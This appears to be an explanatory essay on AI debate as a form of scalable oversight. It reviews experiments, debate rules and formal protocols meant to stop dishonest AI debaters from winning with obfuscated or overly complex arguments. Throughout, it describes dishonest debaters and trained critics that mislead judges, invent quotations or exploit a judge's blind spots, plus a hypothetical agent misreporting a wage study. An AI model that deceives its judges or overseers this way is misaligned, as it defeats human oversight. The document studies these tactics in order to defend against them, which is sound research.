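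Irving thinks that experiments on AI oversight since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem, and that this has kept researchers from studying it in detail. A direct test would need long arguments with a flaw whose location the researchers know, sound arguments of similar length and style, and critics who know the right answer but not where the flaw is. Researchers could then measure how often the critics find the flaw and whether the judge can tell the flawed arguments from the sound ones.

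Barnes would prefer experiments with human judges to use a few thorough debates with well-trained people, and would ask whether they reach the right answer almost every time. Showing a statistically significant gain over a baseline takes many debates, which pushes researchers towards short, cheap ones. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the 2025 discussion, suggested a debate about whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can see the proof. The dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so the honest debater would have to explain why a textbook would be unlikely to use it. That explanation depends on a mathematician's sense of which proofs are natural, the kind of knowledge that is hardest to break into steps.

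## Debate rules that keep arguments checkable

In most of the wage debates so far, the critic knows that the agent wrongly dropped 100 people, but the official loses track of this among claims about software and tax returns. Better rules can help the official follow the critic's point, but only if the critic knows where the flaw is. Barnes and colleagues designed several such rules in 2019, and Barnes and Christiano added more in 2020, usually after a dishonest debater had found a way around the existing ones. They tested the rules mainly in debates among themselves and give no accuracy figures for individual rules.

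### Following one disputed claim

In the structured format that Barnes and colleagues describe, each round has four steps:

1. Both debaters support their positions with two to four claims, written at the same time. A position and its claims must fit in 250 characters.
2. Both debaters object to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
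4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the debaters leave everything else behind.

The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or the debaters reach a maximum number of rounds. The judge then decides who won the last round, and that decides the whole debate.

This format limits how much the judge has to read. Each round allows at most 1,000 characters of argument, or about 170 words, so ten rounds come to about 1,700 words. Most people can read that within the team's ten-minute target, even if the full argument would have thousands of claims. In the wage debate, the critic could object to the claim that the software change deleted pay for people who had jobs. If that objection became the next topic, the defender would no longer gain anything by talking about small employers.

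The drawback is that the honest debater must stake the whole debate on one claim. Barnes and colleagues did not settle who should choose the next topic, so they conservatively let the dishonest debater choose in their tests. An honest critic who raises two good objections and one weak one may then have to defend the weak one. The format also does not limit the debate's depth, and it fails if the critic cannot tell which claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol for that case.

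### Disputing the inference

A dishonest debater can adapt to this format by making claims that are each true but misleading together. Suppose it is true that the 100 records failed the payroll agency's check, that most records that fail it contain wrong wages, and that the agent ran the check before looking at anyone's wages. The critic then loses by disputing any of these claims.

Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given the claims the debaters have made. The critic can choose this question as the next topic, and they call the resulting debate a meta-debate. In the wage study, the critic would argue that a record with a missing month fails the check even if its wages are right. Accurate padding then protects the defender less, because the critic does not have to find a false statement in it.

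The drawback is that the judge has to assess an inference, which is often harder for a layperson than verifying a fact. The official can look up whether the records failed the check, but has to understand what the check measures to decide whether failing it justifies dropping someone. A dishonest critic can also use the question against a sound report, forcing the honest defender to explain a connection that any statistician would take for granted.

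### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from the moment just after the opponent made a statement. A developer can create this copy by running the AI debater again on the transcript up to that point. That transcript doesn't show which claim the debate went on to examine, so the copy can't tailor its answer to that claim. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each. The questioner can ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it chooses, so the judge doesn't spend time on most of the questioning.

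The rule targets words that change meaning. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues partly that two primes lie "between 5 and 10," which is true only if the range includes 5, so the total counts 5 twice. When the honest debater asks what "between" means, the copy of the dishonest debater answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10, so the claim of two primes is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater could have objected that the ranges overlap.

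In the wage debate, the critic can ask a copy of the defender what it meant by calling the 100 records unreliable.

| The copy's answer | What the critic does next |
|---|---|
| The records have gaps | Disputes that gaps are a reason to drop someone |
| The wages in the records are wrong | Disputes that the wages are wrong |
| It avoids the question | Rephrases the question, then shows the official the evasive answers |

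Cross-examination would also catch a careful defender who avoids contradicting its own software story. A copy of the defender from round 2, when it was blaming the software, would probably say the 100 people earned normal wages. The critic could quote this in round 3, when the defender says their incomes were too low to require a tax return.

Honest debaters are not perfectly consistent either. If an honest debater's copies give a badly worded answer 5% of the time, a critic who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one and can choose not to show the judge the other answers. Reporting how often each answer came up would reduce this problem.

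Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but it involves questioning a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate, and human debaters can't be copied. The researchers instead let people go back and replay a debate after a surprising answer, which relies on good faith. They also proposed, but had not tested, teams of two in which a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate also answers the question. The rule is much easier to apply with AI debaters because they can be copied, but the training experiments that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2026 did not include it.

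### Charging for another round

A dishonest debater who sometimes gets to choose the topic can keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reaches a claim the judge can assess. To discourage this, Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to open a new branch. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses the next topic. If both are, one is picked at random to choose it.

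Deducting points for each new branch discourages pointless delay, but it may not deter a debater who can win by confusing the judge. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each new branch loses the debater 0.02. An honest debater who needs ten more rounds to reach a checkable fact could lose 0.2 points. If confusing the judge raises a dishonest debater's chance of winning from 10% to 50%, it adds 0.4 points to their expected score, which outweighs the penalty for almost 20 rounds. A penalty large enough to deter this would also deter honest debaters who need several rounds.

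Michael and colleagues instead took 0.05 off the judge's score for each round. This encouraged judges to stop when they seemed unlikely to learn much from another round. The penalty limits how long a debate can tire a judge, but the debater who caused the delay loses no points.

### Word limits and last words

Word limits have the best evidence of any rule here, since they stopped critics from taking over Google DeepMind's training runs, but Kenton and colleagues still want a less restrictive replacement. The structured format's 250-character limit allows only about 40 words, which is often too few to define an unfamiliar concept. Barnes and colleagues therefore let debaters number a piece of text and refer to it by that number. This saves space, and the judge can trust that the number stands for the exact words.

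Another rule limits new evidence. In the detective debates that Liu and colleagues modelled on school and college competitions, rebuttals could reinterpret evidence but not add any. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, argues more generally that competitive formats offer ready-made rules against gaming. In the wage debate, a ban on new evidence would stop the defender from bringing up tax rules late, but also the critic from bringing up tax returns. Liu and colleagues could not measure the rule's effect because all their debates used it, and manipulative tactics worked despite it.

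Whoever speaks last can make an accusation that nobody answers, as the critics trained by Wells and colleagues learned to do. If both sides write their closing statements at the same time, neither has this advantage, but both can make claims that go unanswered, so the rule needs a ban on new claims in closing statements. The honest debater also loses the chance to correct a lie in the other side's closing.

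Carro and colleagues had debaters write every turn simultaneously, because an earlier study found that taking turns can bias a judge towards the second speaker. They also showed the judge each pair of arguments in both orders. They did not compare simultaneous closings with sequential ones, so their results do not show how much the rule helps.

### Evidence the judge can check directly

A verified quotation lets the judge accept evidence without trusting the debater who presents it. Checking quotations would have stopped one of the bluffs in DeepMind's experiments, where critics invented quotations from the proposer's solution. But verified quotations alone are not enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that early debates using short verified quotations from stories did not make judges significantly more accurate. Later successes with similar material came from different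 debaters and longer exchanges.

Some kinds of evidence can help a judge more than a quotation can. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman suggests that debaters link to scientific papers or supply code that the judge can run. The critic in the wage study could supply a short script that calculates the programme's effect, showing a gain of $0 with the 100 people and $200 without them.

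This shows the official that the result depends entirely on the 100 records, which makes most of the other disputes irrelevant. It does not show whether the agent should have excluded them. If the records were corrupted copies, the program would give the same two figures, and the honest defender would need a second program to match each copy to its original. The official also has to trust that each program does what the debater says, and an error can go unnoticed in a long program just as it can in a long argument.

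### Verdicts of "not established"

A judge who must pick a winner may reward a debater for arguments that nobody has checked. Bowman wants judges to stay at 50–50 unless one side has given a fully satisfactory reason to believe its answer. A judge might think one debater was clearer and answered every point, and still stay at 50–50. Many debates would end without a decision, but Bowman accepts this as long as the decisions judges do make are right.

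Human judges are only partly able to do this. Across all the people in Carro and colleagues' study who had read a debate on the topic they were judging, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0%, but discarded 72.4% of the verdicts. The trained judges in Michael and colleagues' study did better, but Bowman says they still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

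Scoring an undecided debate in training is harder. Suppose a draw gives the proposer q points and the critic 1 − q, and that a dishonest debater in either role would win only 10% of the time if the judge could follow the argument. A dishonest proposer then gains from confusing the judge whenever q is above 0.1, and a dishonest critic gains whenever q is below 0.9, so no value of q discourages both. In preliminary training runs where Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, debate did no better than training without a critic.

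One solution is to put the burden of proof on whoever adds complexity. The judge would ignore any claim still unsettled at the end and decide on the rest. After three rounds of the wage debate, the official would ignore the defender's four open claims. That would leave three facts: the records failed a check, the company changed its software, and people with very low incomes need not file tax returns. None of these justifies dropping 100 people, so the official would rule that the report had not established its result. A critic who raised nine vague doubts about a sound report would also have to support them.

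The rule could produce wrong decisions when the honest side needs a long explanation. If the records were corrupted copies but the official ran out of time to confirm it, the official would ignore a true explanation and reject a sound report. That may be acceptable when a wrong approval is much worse than a delay. None of the experiments described here tested this way of assigning the burden of proof.

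### Checklists, warnings and training

Other remedies are meant to improve the judging. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before ruling. They cite courtroom research in which checklists and similar aids made judges' decisions more consistent. More consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, since a checklist can omit the question that matters. Nobody in Liu and colleagues' own study used a checklist, so its value in debate is unknown.

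Warnings look less promising. Liu and colleagues cite research finding that general warnings and labels on AI-generated text are insufficient, and the receivers in the Harvard experiment overrated long reports despite knowing what such reports usually meant. A specific instruction such as "Find the evidence that these 100 people had jobs" might work better. In the detective study, judges who relied on physical evidence were more often right, but this doesn't show that telling judges to look for it would help.

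Training gives judges practice and feedback on their mistakes. Bowman hopes to train them on questions with known answers and then rely on them for harder ones, but it is not yet known whether the skill carries over. An audience member objected that debaters would learn to hide errors in people's blind spots. Bowman replied that careful judges should eventually stop falling for a fallacy if someone points it out every time. Bowman also expected debate to need only a small group of highly trained judges, but conceded that it would fail if some blind spots remained. DeepMind's experiments cannot settle this disagreement because their AI judge never learned from its mistakes.

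### Juries

A jury may protect against blind spots that only some of its members have. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a single judge's systematic errors, and proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy. It works when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If the jurors share a bias, combining their verdicts can make it worse. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) also argues for diverse juries.

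Suppose each of three jurors is normally right 80% of the time, but jargon reduces this to 20% for any juror vulnerable to it. If only one juror is vulnerable and the jurors' errors are otherwise independent, the majority is still right 70% of the time. If all three are vulnerable, the majority is right only 10% of the time, which is worse than a single vulnerable juror.

Voting helped the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study. The researchers also tested diversity directly with AI judges told to start with either a true or a false belief about the topic. These judges read a debate, gave a verdict and then discussed it with each other.

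| Jury of seven AI judges | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Different models with different personas | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Discussion helped only the diverse jury. In diverse juries, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8% versus 11.1% of the time). In juries made up of copies of one model, they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% versus 8.6%). Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

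These results support part of the case for diverse juries, but Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so they cannot tell which change mattered. They also did not test voting in diverse juries. More importantly, the debaters had not trained to exploit the jury, so the study does not show that diversity limits judge hacking. In Zhou's experiment, a model trained against a panel of three different AI judges learned to fool the panel more often. Juries also multiply the work of judging, and increasing the AI juries from three members to seven did not make them significantly more accurate.

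### When a computer checks every step

These rules are needed because a judge can check only part of a long argument. If a computer can check all of it, errors no longer go unnoticed because of the argument's length. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI newsletter, 2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

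A person spending ten seconds on each line would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the proof. But the computer checks every line, so adding steps makes the check take longer without making an error more likely to go undetected.

Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident in 2019 that debate would work for formal mathematics, which is partly why they studied physics puzzles that needed little formal maths. When a computer can check a whole proof, a judge may not need a debate. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano say that if there is enough computing power to check every step of an ordinary argument, both debaters can write out their full arguments and an AI model trained to imitate a human checker can read them. But such a model makes mistakes, and if it wrongly objected to one sound step in 1,000, it would raise about 17,000 false alarms in an argument of 17 million steps.

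Even with Lean, people have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The Riemann hypothesis states that all points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of one half. If someone had defined the function wrongly, Lean could have confirmed a proof of a different statement. The statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, so mathematicians can examine them closely.

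The agent in the wage study could likewise give a valid formal proof that participants earned $200 more than the comparison group, while defining a participant as someone with a complete payroll record. The error would be in that definition, and a critic could point the official to it, which is easier than finding a fault among hundreds of steps. But Lean cannot establish whether the 100 people were out of work. For that, the official still needs payroll records, tax returns or someone who can ask their employers.

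## Protocols proved to make dishonest complexity lose

Barnes and colleagues kept changing their debate rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways around them. Some computer scientists have tried to end this cycle by designing rules and proving that no dishonest strategy can beat them. Such a proof also covers strategies nobody has thought of yet, including new ways of making an argument long or deep. But it holds only under assumptions that a real debate may not meet.

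### What a proof about debate guarantees

These proofs treat human judgement as a black box. A debater or judge can put a question to it and get an answer, but cannot see how it works. A protocol then has to meet two requirements:

- **Completeness:** If the proposer's answer is right, an honest proposer will probably win, whatever the critic does.
- **Soundness:** If the answer is wrong, an honest critic will probably win, whatever the proposer does.

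The honest side needs only a small advantage in each debate, because a developer can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If the honest side wins 60% of the time, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

Irving and colleagues' original result met both requirements, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. The newer work also requires that the honest debater not work much harder than it would to solve the problem alone, and that the judge need few human answers. In the wage study, the critic would never do much more work than the agent did, and the official would answer a handful of questions however long the report was.

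### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, introduced protocols that are cheap for the honest debater and even cheaper for the judge. The simplest has three steps:

1. The proposer writes out every step of its work.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, the critic wins, and otherwise the proposer wins.

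Each step either follows mechanically from a few earlier ones or records how a person would answer a question. In the wage study, most steps would be sums, but one would record that a careful person would agree to drop anyone with gaps in their payroll records. The critic points to that step, and the official then judges only that step.

Padding does not help the defender here. Adding 9,000 accurate steps to a 1,000-step analysis gives the critic ten times as much to check, but the defender also has to write ten times as much. The official still checks one step. The critic can find the flaw without knowing in advance where it is, by redoing the whole analysis and seeing where its results differ. An obfuscated argument of 1,000 steps would therefore fail, as long as the defender wrote out every step in a form that a person could check.

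In another version, the proposer gives only the computation's state at the halfway point, and the two sides then repeatedly halve the part in dispute, as in the prime-number debate. The judge has to read each halfway state, so this version suits computations that need little memory.

People do not always give the same answer to a question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the proposer predict how often people would say yes. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic disputes the prediction, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw.

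This version also assumes that if every human answer's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K times that amount. Without this assumption, slightly wrong predictions could add up over a long computation. The number of human answers needed then depends on K but not on the length of the computation, though it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol's formula gives roughly 20 million human answers about the one disputed step. A tighter analysis might lower this figure.

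The main limitation is that the proposer must write out a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. Some of an AI system's reasoning might have no such form, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that people could in theory reproduce it with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps, because human judgement is also a kind of computation. But the human version can still be too long to write out. The debaters would then have to explore only part of it, which brings back the problem of finding the faulty branch.

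### Estimating sub-claims instead of attacking them

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) designed prover-estimator debate for arguments too long to write out. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, but does not have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. At the end, a person judges the last sub-claim.

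Suppose the estimator gave the last sub-claim a probability p, and let t be 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if not. A proposer who said the estimate was too low scores t − p, and one who said it was too high scores p − t. The estimator loses whatever the proposer gains. Earlier rounds have no human verdict, so the score compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the sub-claims.

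To see how this deals with a hidden flaw, suppose the defender of the wage study offers ten sub-claims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate, the critic would have to choose one to attack and would pick a true one nine times out of ten. In this protocol, the estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim a probability of 90%. If the proposer picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average score is

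0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying 90% is too high also gives an average gain of zero. The proposer cannot gain from a flaw it cannot find, because it now has to show where the estimator is wrong. If all ten sub-claims were true and the proposer knew it, it could say "too low" every time and always gain 0.1.

But a dishonest estimator can use the same estimates against a true claim. It gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true, which is wrong by 1, and then gives each of the ten sub-claims 90%, which is wrong by only 0.1. This splits one large error into ten small ones, and the proposer can challenge only one of them. To counter this, the protocol makes each round count ρ times as much as the one before. If ρ is 4, an error of 0.1 in the next round counts as 0.4, which is still less than 1. With more layers of sub-claims, the error would shrink further.

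The honest proposer therefore needs an argument that small errors cannot overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim can change the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. With ρ = 4, an estimator who is wrong by 1 about the conclusion must be wrong by at least 0.25 about some sub-claim. The next round multiplies that error by four, so the error no longer shrinks from one round to the next.

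Only the honest proposer needs a stable argument. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument even if it is unstable, but the protocol also rejects a true claim if the only available arguments for it are unstable. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the protocol, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it solved the original examples of obfuscated arguments.

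### What the average-case guarantee leaves out

The 2025 protocol guarantees accuracy only on average over many questions. If training works as the theory assumes, the proposer answers all but a small fraction correctly, but any particular answer could still be wrong. A developer might have good reason to believe that 99% of an agent's reports are right without knowing whether the wage study is one of them.

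The guarantee also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the proposer commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds with one suited to that particular proposer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the proposer.

They prove that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. Their proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting any error that the proposer could exploit. Each correction requires knowing the right answers, so, as they point out, nobody could run this procedure in practice. The finished estimator can also be very large, because its size grows in proportion to q × 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. For ten sub-claims, 2<sup>3q</sup> is about a billion, and for 99 it is about 10<sup>89</sup>.

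Three authors who joined for the July 2026 revision found and fixed an error in the original theorem. Its definition of stability used the probability of each sub-claim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

### A critic who can object to sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer splits a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If the critic shows that a few errors would overturn the conclusion, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-claim at random and the debate continues with that. A person judges the final sub-claim.

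Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent doing social science research. Suppose everyone agrees to accept one of its statistical assumptions if most of the relevant papers are sound and support it. There are 99 papers, and the agent says that 66 meet both conditions. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 really do, so the agent must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding an error, or about 26%. With many more papers, the minimum chance is about 1/4 if the agent still says that two thirds meet the conditions.

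If the agent says only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the majority. The critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest errors if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
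| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The sensitivity in the last column is 1 divided by the chance of finding an error. The debaters agree on a sensitivity limit before they start, and with a limit of 4 the proposer would lose immediately in the first two rows. A dishonest critic cannot make an argument look more sensitive than it is, because the sensitivity follows from the proposer's own answers and the agreed rule for combining them.

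For other rules, Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. The critic gives each sub-claim i a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that makes this possible:

ρ = min Σ t<sub>i</sub>.

The critic then picks sub-claim i with probability t<sub>i</sub>/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the wrong sub-claims must form one of these sets, so their weights add up to at least 1 and the critic picks a wrong sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

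Some sub-claims matter more than others. Suppose the wage result stands if the agent was right to exclude the 100 records and at least two of three further tests show a gain. The defender says that all four sub-claims are true. An error about the exclusion is enough to overturn the result, so the exclusion gets a weight of 1. Errors about two of the tests would also overturn it, so each test gets a weight of 1/2. The sensitivity is 2.5, and the critic picks the exclusion 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. The critic can do this without knowing which sub-claim is false.

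### Following the argument down three levels

The same calculation applies when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. At each level, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of continuing from a false claim to a false sub-claim. After d levels, it reaches a false claim that a person can reject with probability at least

1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

Suppose each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the sensitivity is 4 and the argument is three levels deep. A complete check would cover 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. A single run of the debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1 in 4<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 64. The chance of catching it at least once in n runs is

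1 − (63/64)<sup>n</sup>,

which reaches 99% after 293 runs. If each person judges one claim per run, that takes 293 judgements instead of 970,299.

Without the limit on sensitivity, the proposer could claim at every level that 50 of 99 sub-claims were true. The critic's chance of success would fall to 1 in 125,000 per run, and a 99% chance would take about 576,000 runs. The proposer gains by making the conclusion depend on every detail, which is a precise form of escalating complexity. The number of sub-claims alone matters much less. If the proposer says that two thirds of 9,900 papers support a false claim, one random check still finds an error about a quarter of the time.

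### Why honesty is the best strategy for both sides

In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. An honest proposer with a suitable argument always wins, and an honest critic catches a wrong answer with near certainty over enough runs. Unlike the estimator, the critic does not have to change its method for each new proposer, which Li and colleagues argue should make training more stable. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, so it would cover the wage study itself, not just the average report.

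They also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a critic and judge who want to be right with probability at least 1 − ε must together ask at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup>

questions about the claims at the bottom. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 99% reliability, that is 63 questions. The reason is that someone who asks fewer will probably miss some set of claims whose answers would change the conclusion. The proposer could be wrong about exactly those claims, and nothing the critic and judge had seen would look different.

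The limit counts both the questions that people answer and those the critic settles by predicting what a person would say. The official in the wage study might therefore need to answer fewer than 63 questions, if the critic could do most of the searching and bring back a claim it believed to be false.

The limit also assumes that the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Li and colleagues suggest that better protocols might use the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had suggested a similar method, in which the critic gives the proposer a related problem whose answer the critic already knows. For example, if the proposer claims that a huge number has no factors in any of several ranges, the critic could multiply two large primes and ask which range contains a factor of the result. A proposer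 who cannot answer probably could not have found a factor of the original number either. That failure would show that the argument depends on questions the proposer cannot answer, but nobody has yet turned the idea into a general solution.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that a judge must inspect in a debate to decide correctly.

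They picture the proposer's work as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic writes down the location of one that is wrong. The judge reads the location, then the output of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of m gates, this takes at most

log<sub>2</sub>(m) + 3

bits, or 23 for a million gates. If the proposer doubles the size of its argument, the judge has to read only one more bit.

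The judge cannot read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits, and choosing them at random saves at most about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs "around 20 queries" in practice for an input of that size, regardless of how complex the problem is, but that is closer to the minimum than to the typical number. Their formula gives 43 bits for a computation with a trillion gates, which is still tiny compared with the length of the debate.

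The result does not show that a critic can find the wrong gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and leave open the case of limited debaters. In an obfuscated argument, the wrong gate's location might take only 20 bits to write down, but the critic does not know it. The measure also counts bits instead of the effort needed to judge them. The official can read "the exclusion was justified: yes" in a second and still need hours to decide whether it is true.

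### When people give wrong answers

Li and colleagues' protocol treats human answers as correct by definition, so an honest proposer never loses. If people instead misjudged 1% of the claims at the bottom at random, they would have a 95% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one true claim over 293 runs. A judge who ruled against the proposer after a single rejection would then almost always reject honest answers.

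Having three people judge each claim and taking the majority would reduce that chance to about 8% if their mistakes were independent. Errors that people share, such as trusting confident jargon too much, would remain. A dishonest critic who could choose which claim to show would also look for one that people tend to misjudge.

Occasional random mistakes do less damage in training, where the average reward matters more than any one verdict. With a 1% error rate, the honest proposer in this example loses 1% of debates, and one with a wrong answer loses at least 2.5%. Honesty still earns a higher average reward, but the difference is small, and learning from it would take many debates.

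### Whether true claims have sturdy arguments

If a conclusion needs all its sub-claims to be true, its sensitivity equals the number of sub-claims. A proof with 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000, so a critic who chooses steps at random gains nothing over checking them all. Barnes objected that the original version of prover-estimator debate therefore ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical sub-claims and keeping their protocol for less exact ones, such as claims about what a body of research shows.

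The wage study is not mathematics, but its result still depends on one decision, whether to drop the 100 records. Suppose the records are corrupted copies, so the agent was right to drop them. An honest defender who supports this with a single chain of reasoning could lose because the argument is too sensitive. The defender would do better with five separate signs that the records are copies, such as matching employee numbers and identical start dates, if the official agrees that any three are enough. When the defender claims that all five are present, the sensitivity is only 5/3. If the conclusion is wrong, checking one sign at random finds an error at least 60% of the time.

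It is not known whether honest debaters can usually find arguments like this. Brown-Cohen and Irving expected them to come mainly from independent pieces of evidence, but wondered whether a judge could tell when evidence is independent. That matters because the official also has to agree on a rule for combining the evidence. Suppose the rule is to accept that wages rose if most reports found a rise. The three reports that share a faulty payroll file would then pass, because each sub-claim "this report found a rise" is true and the critic has no false sub-claim to catch. The mistake is in the rule, which the protocol assumes everyone has already checked.

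A judge may not need a second debater if the first one's argument is robust enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether developers can count on having two equally capable debaters, one of them truthful. They designed protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a judge who makes spot checks. These protocols work if changing a small share of the human answers would never change the result. The number of spot checks grows with the inverse of that share (1/0.1 if the result survives changes to up to 10% of the answers), not with the length of the computation.

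Chen and colleagues also have protocols for fragile computations, but only when the answers follow a particular mathematical pattern. Other researchers had already proved that no single-adviser protocol can work for every computation that relies on a black box. Chen and colleagues suggest making results sturdier by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority.

Debate has one practical advantage over Chen and colleagues' approach, which requires a complete description of the computation at the start. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the proposer can break down each claim as the debate reaches it, so the defender of the wage study would not have to plan a response to every possible objection before the critic speaks.

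### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A proof that a protocol rewards honesty does not ensure that training will produce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a developer could tell from the proposer's average score whether prover-estimator debate had worked. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, an honest proposer can guarantee an average of at least 1/256, and a well-trained estimator can keep a proposer that is often wrong clearly below that. This is a small difference to detect when a single round's score can reach 1. A high score could also mean that the estimator is badly trained.

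Guan and Hou's experiment from June 2026 appears to be the only published attempt to train language models this way, and its small Llama models failed to learn the game. The proposer's reward stayed around or below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model. The estimator did not improve reliably either, although its task was easier than in the theory. The researchers trained it directly on verdicts from stronger AI models, which stood in for the human judge and assessed the sub-claims as well as the final claim.

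Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can pick up, and argue that scale was not the only cause. The evidence for this is limited, because even their largest model was small and trained for only 120 iterations over four days. They also list noisy verdicts and incoherent sub-claims as likely causes. Since the proposer barely changed, the experiment could not show whether a capable proposer would end up honest.

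Guan and Hou recommend solving these problems one at a time before testing the whole protocol again. Researchers would first use claims that a program can check, then train the estimator on coherent sub-claims, then train both sides together, and leave hidden flaws for last. Li and colleagues' protocol might be easier to train because the critic can follow a fixed procedure, but no experiment seems to have tried it.
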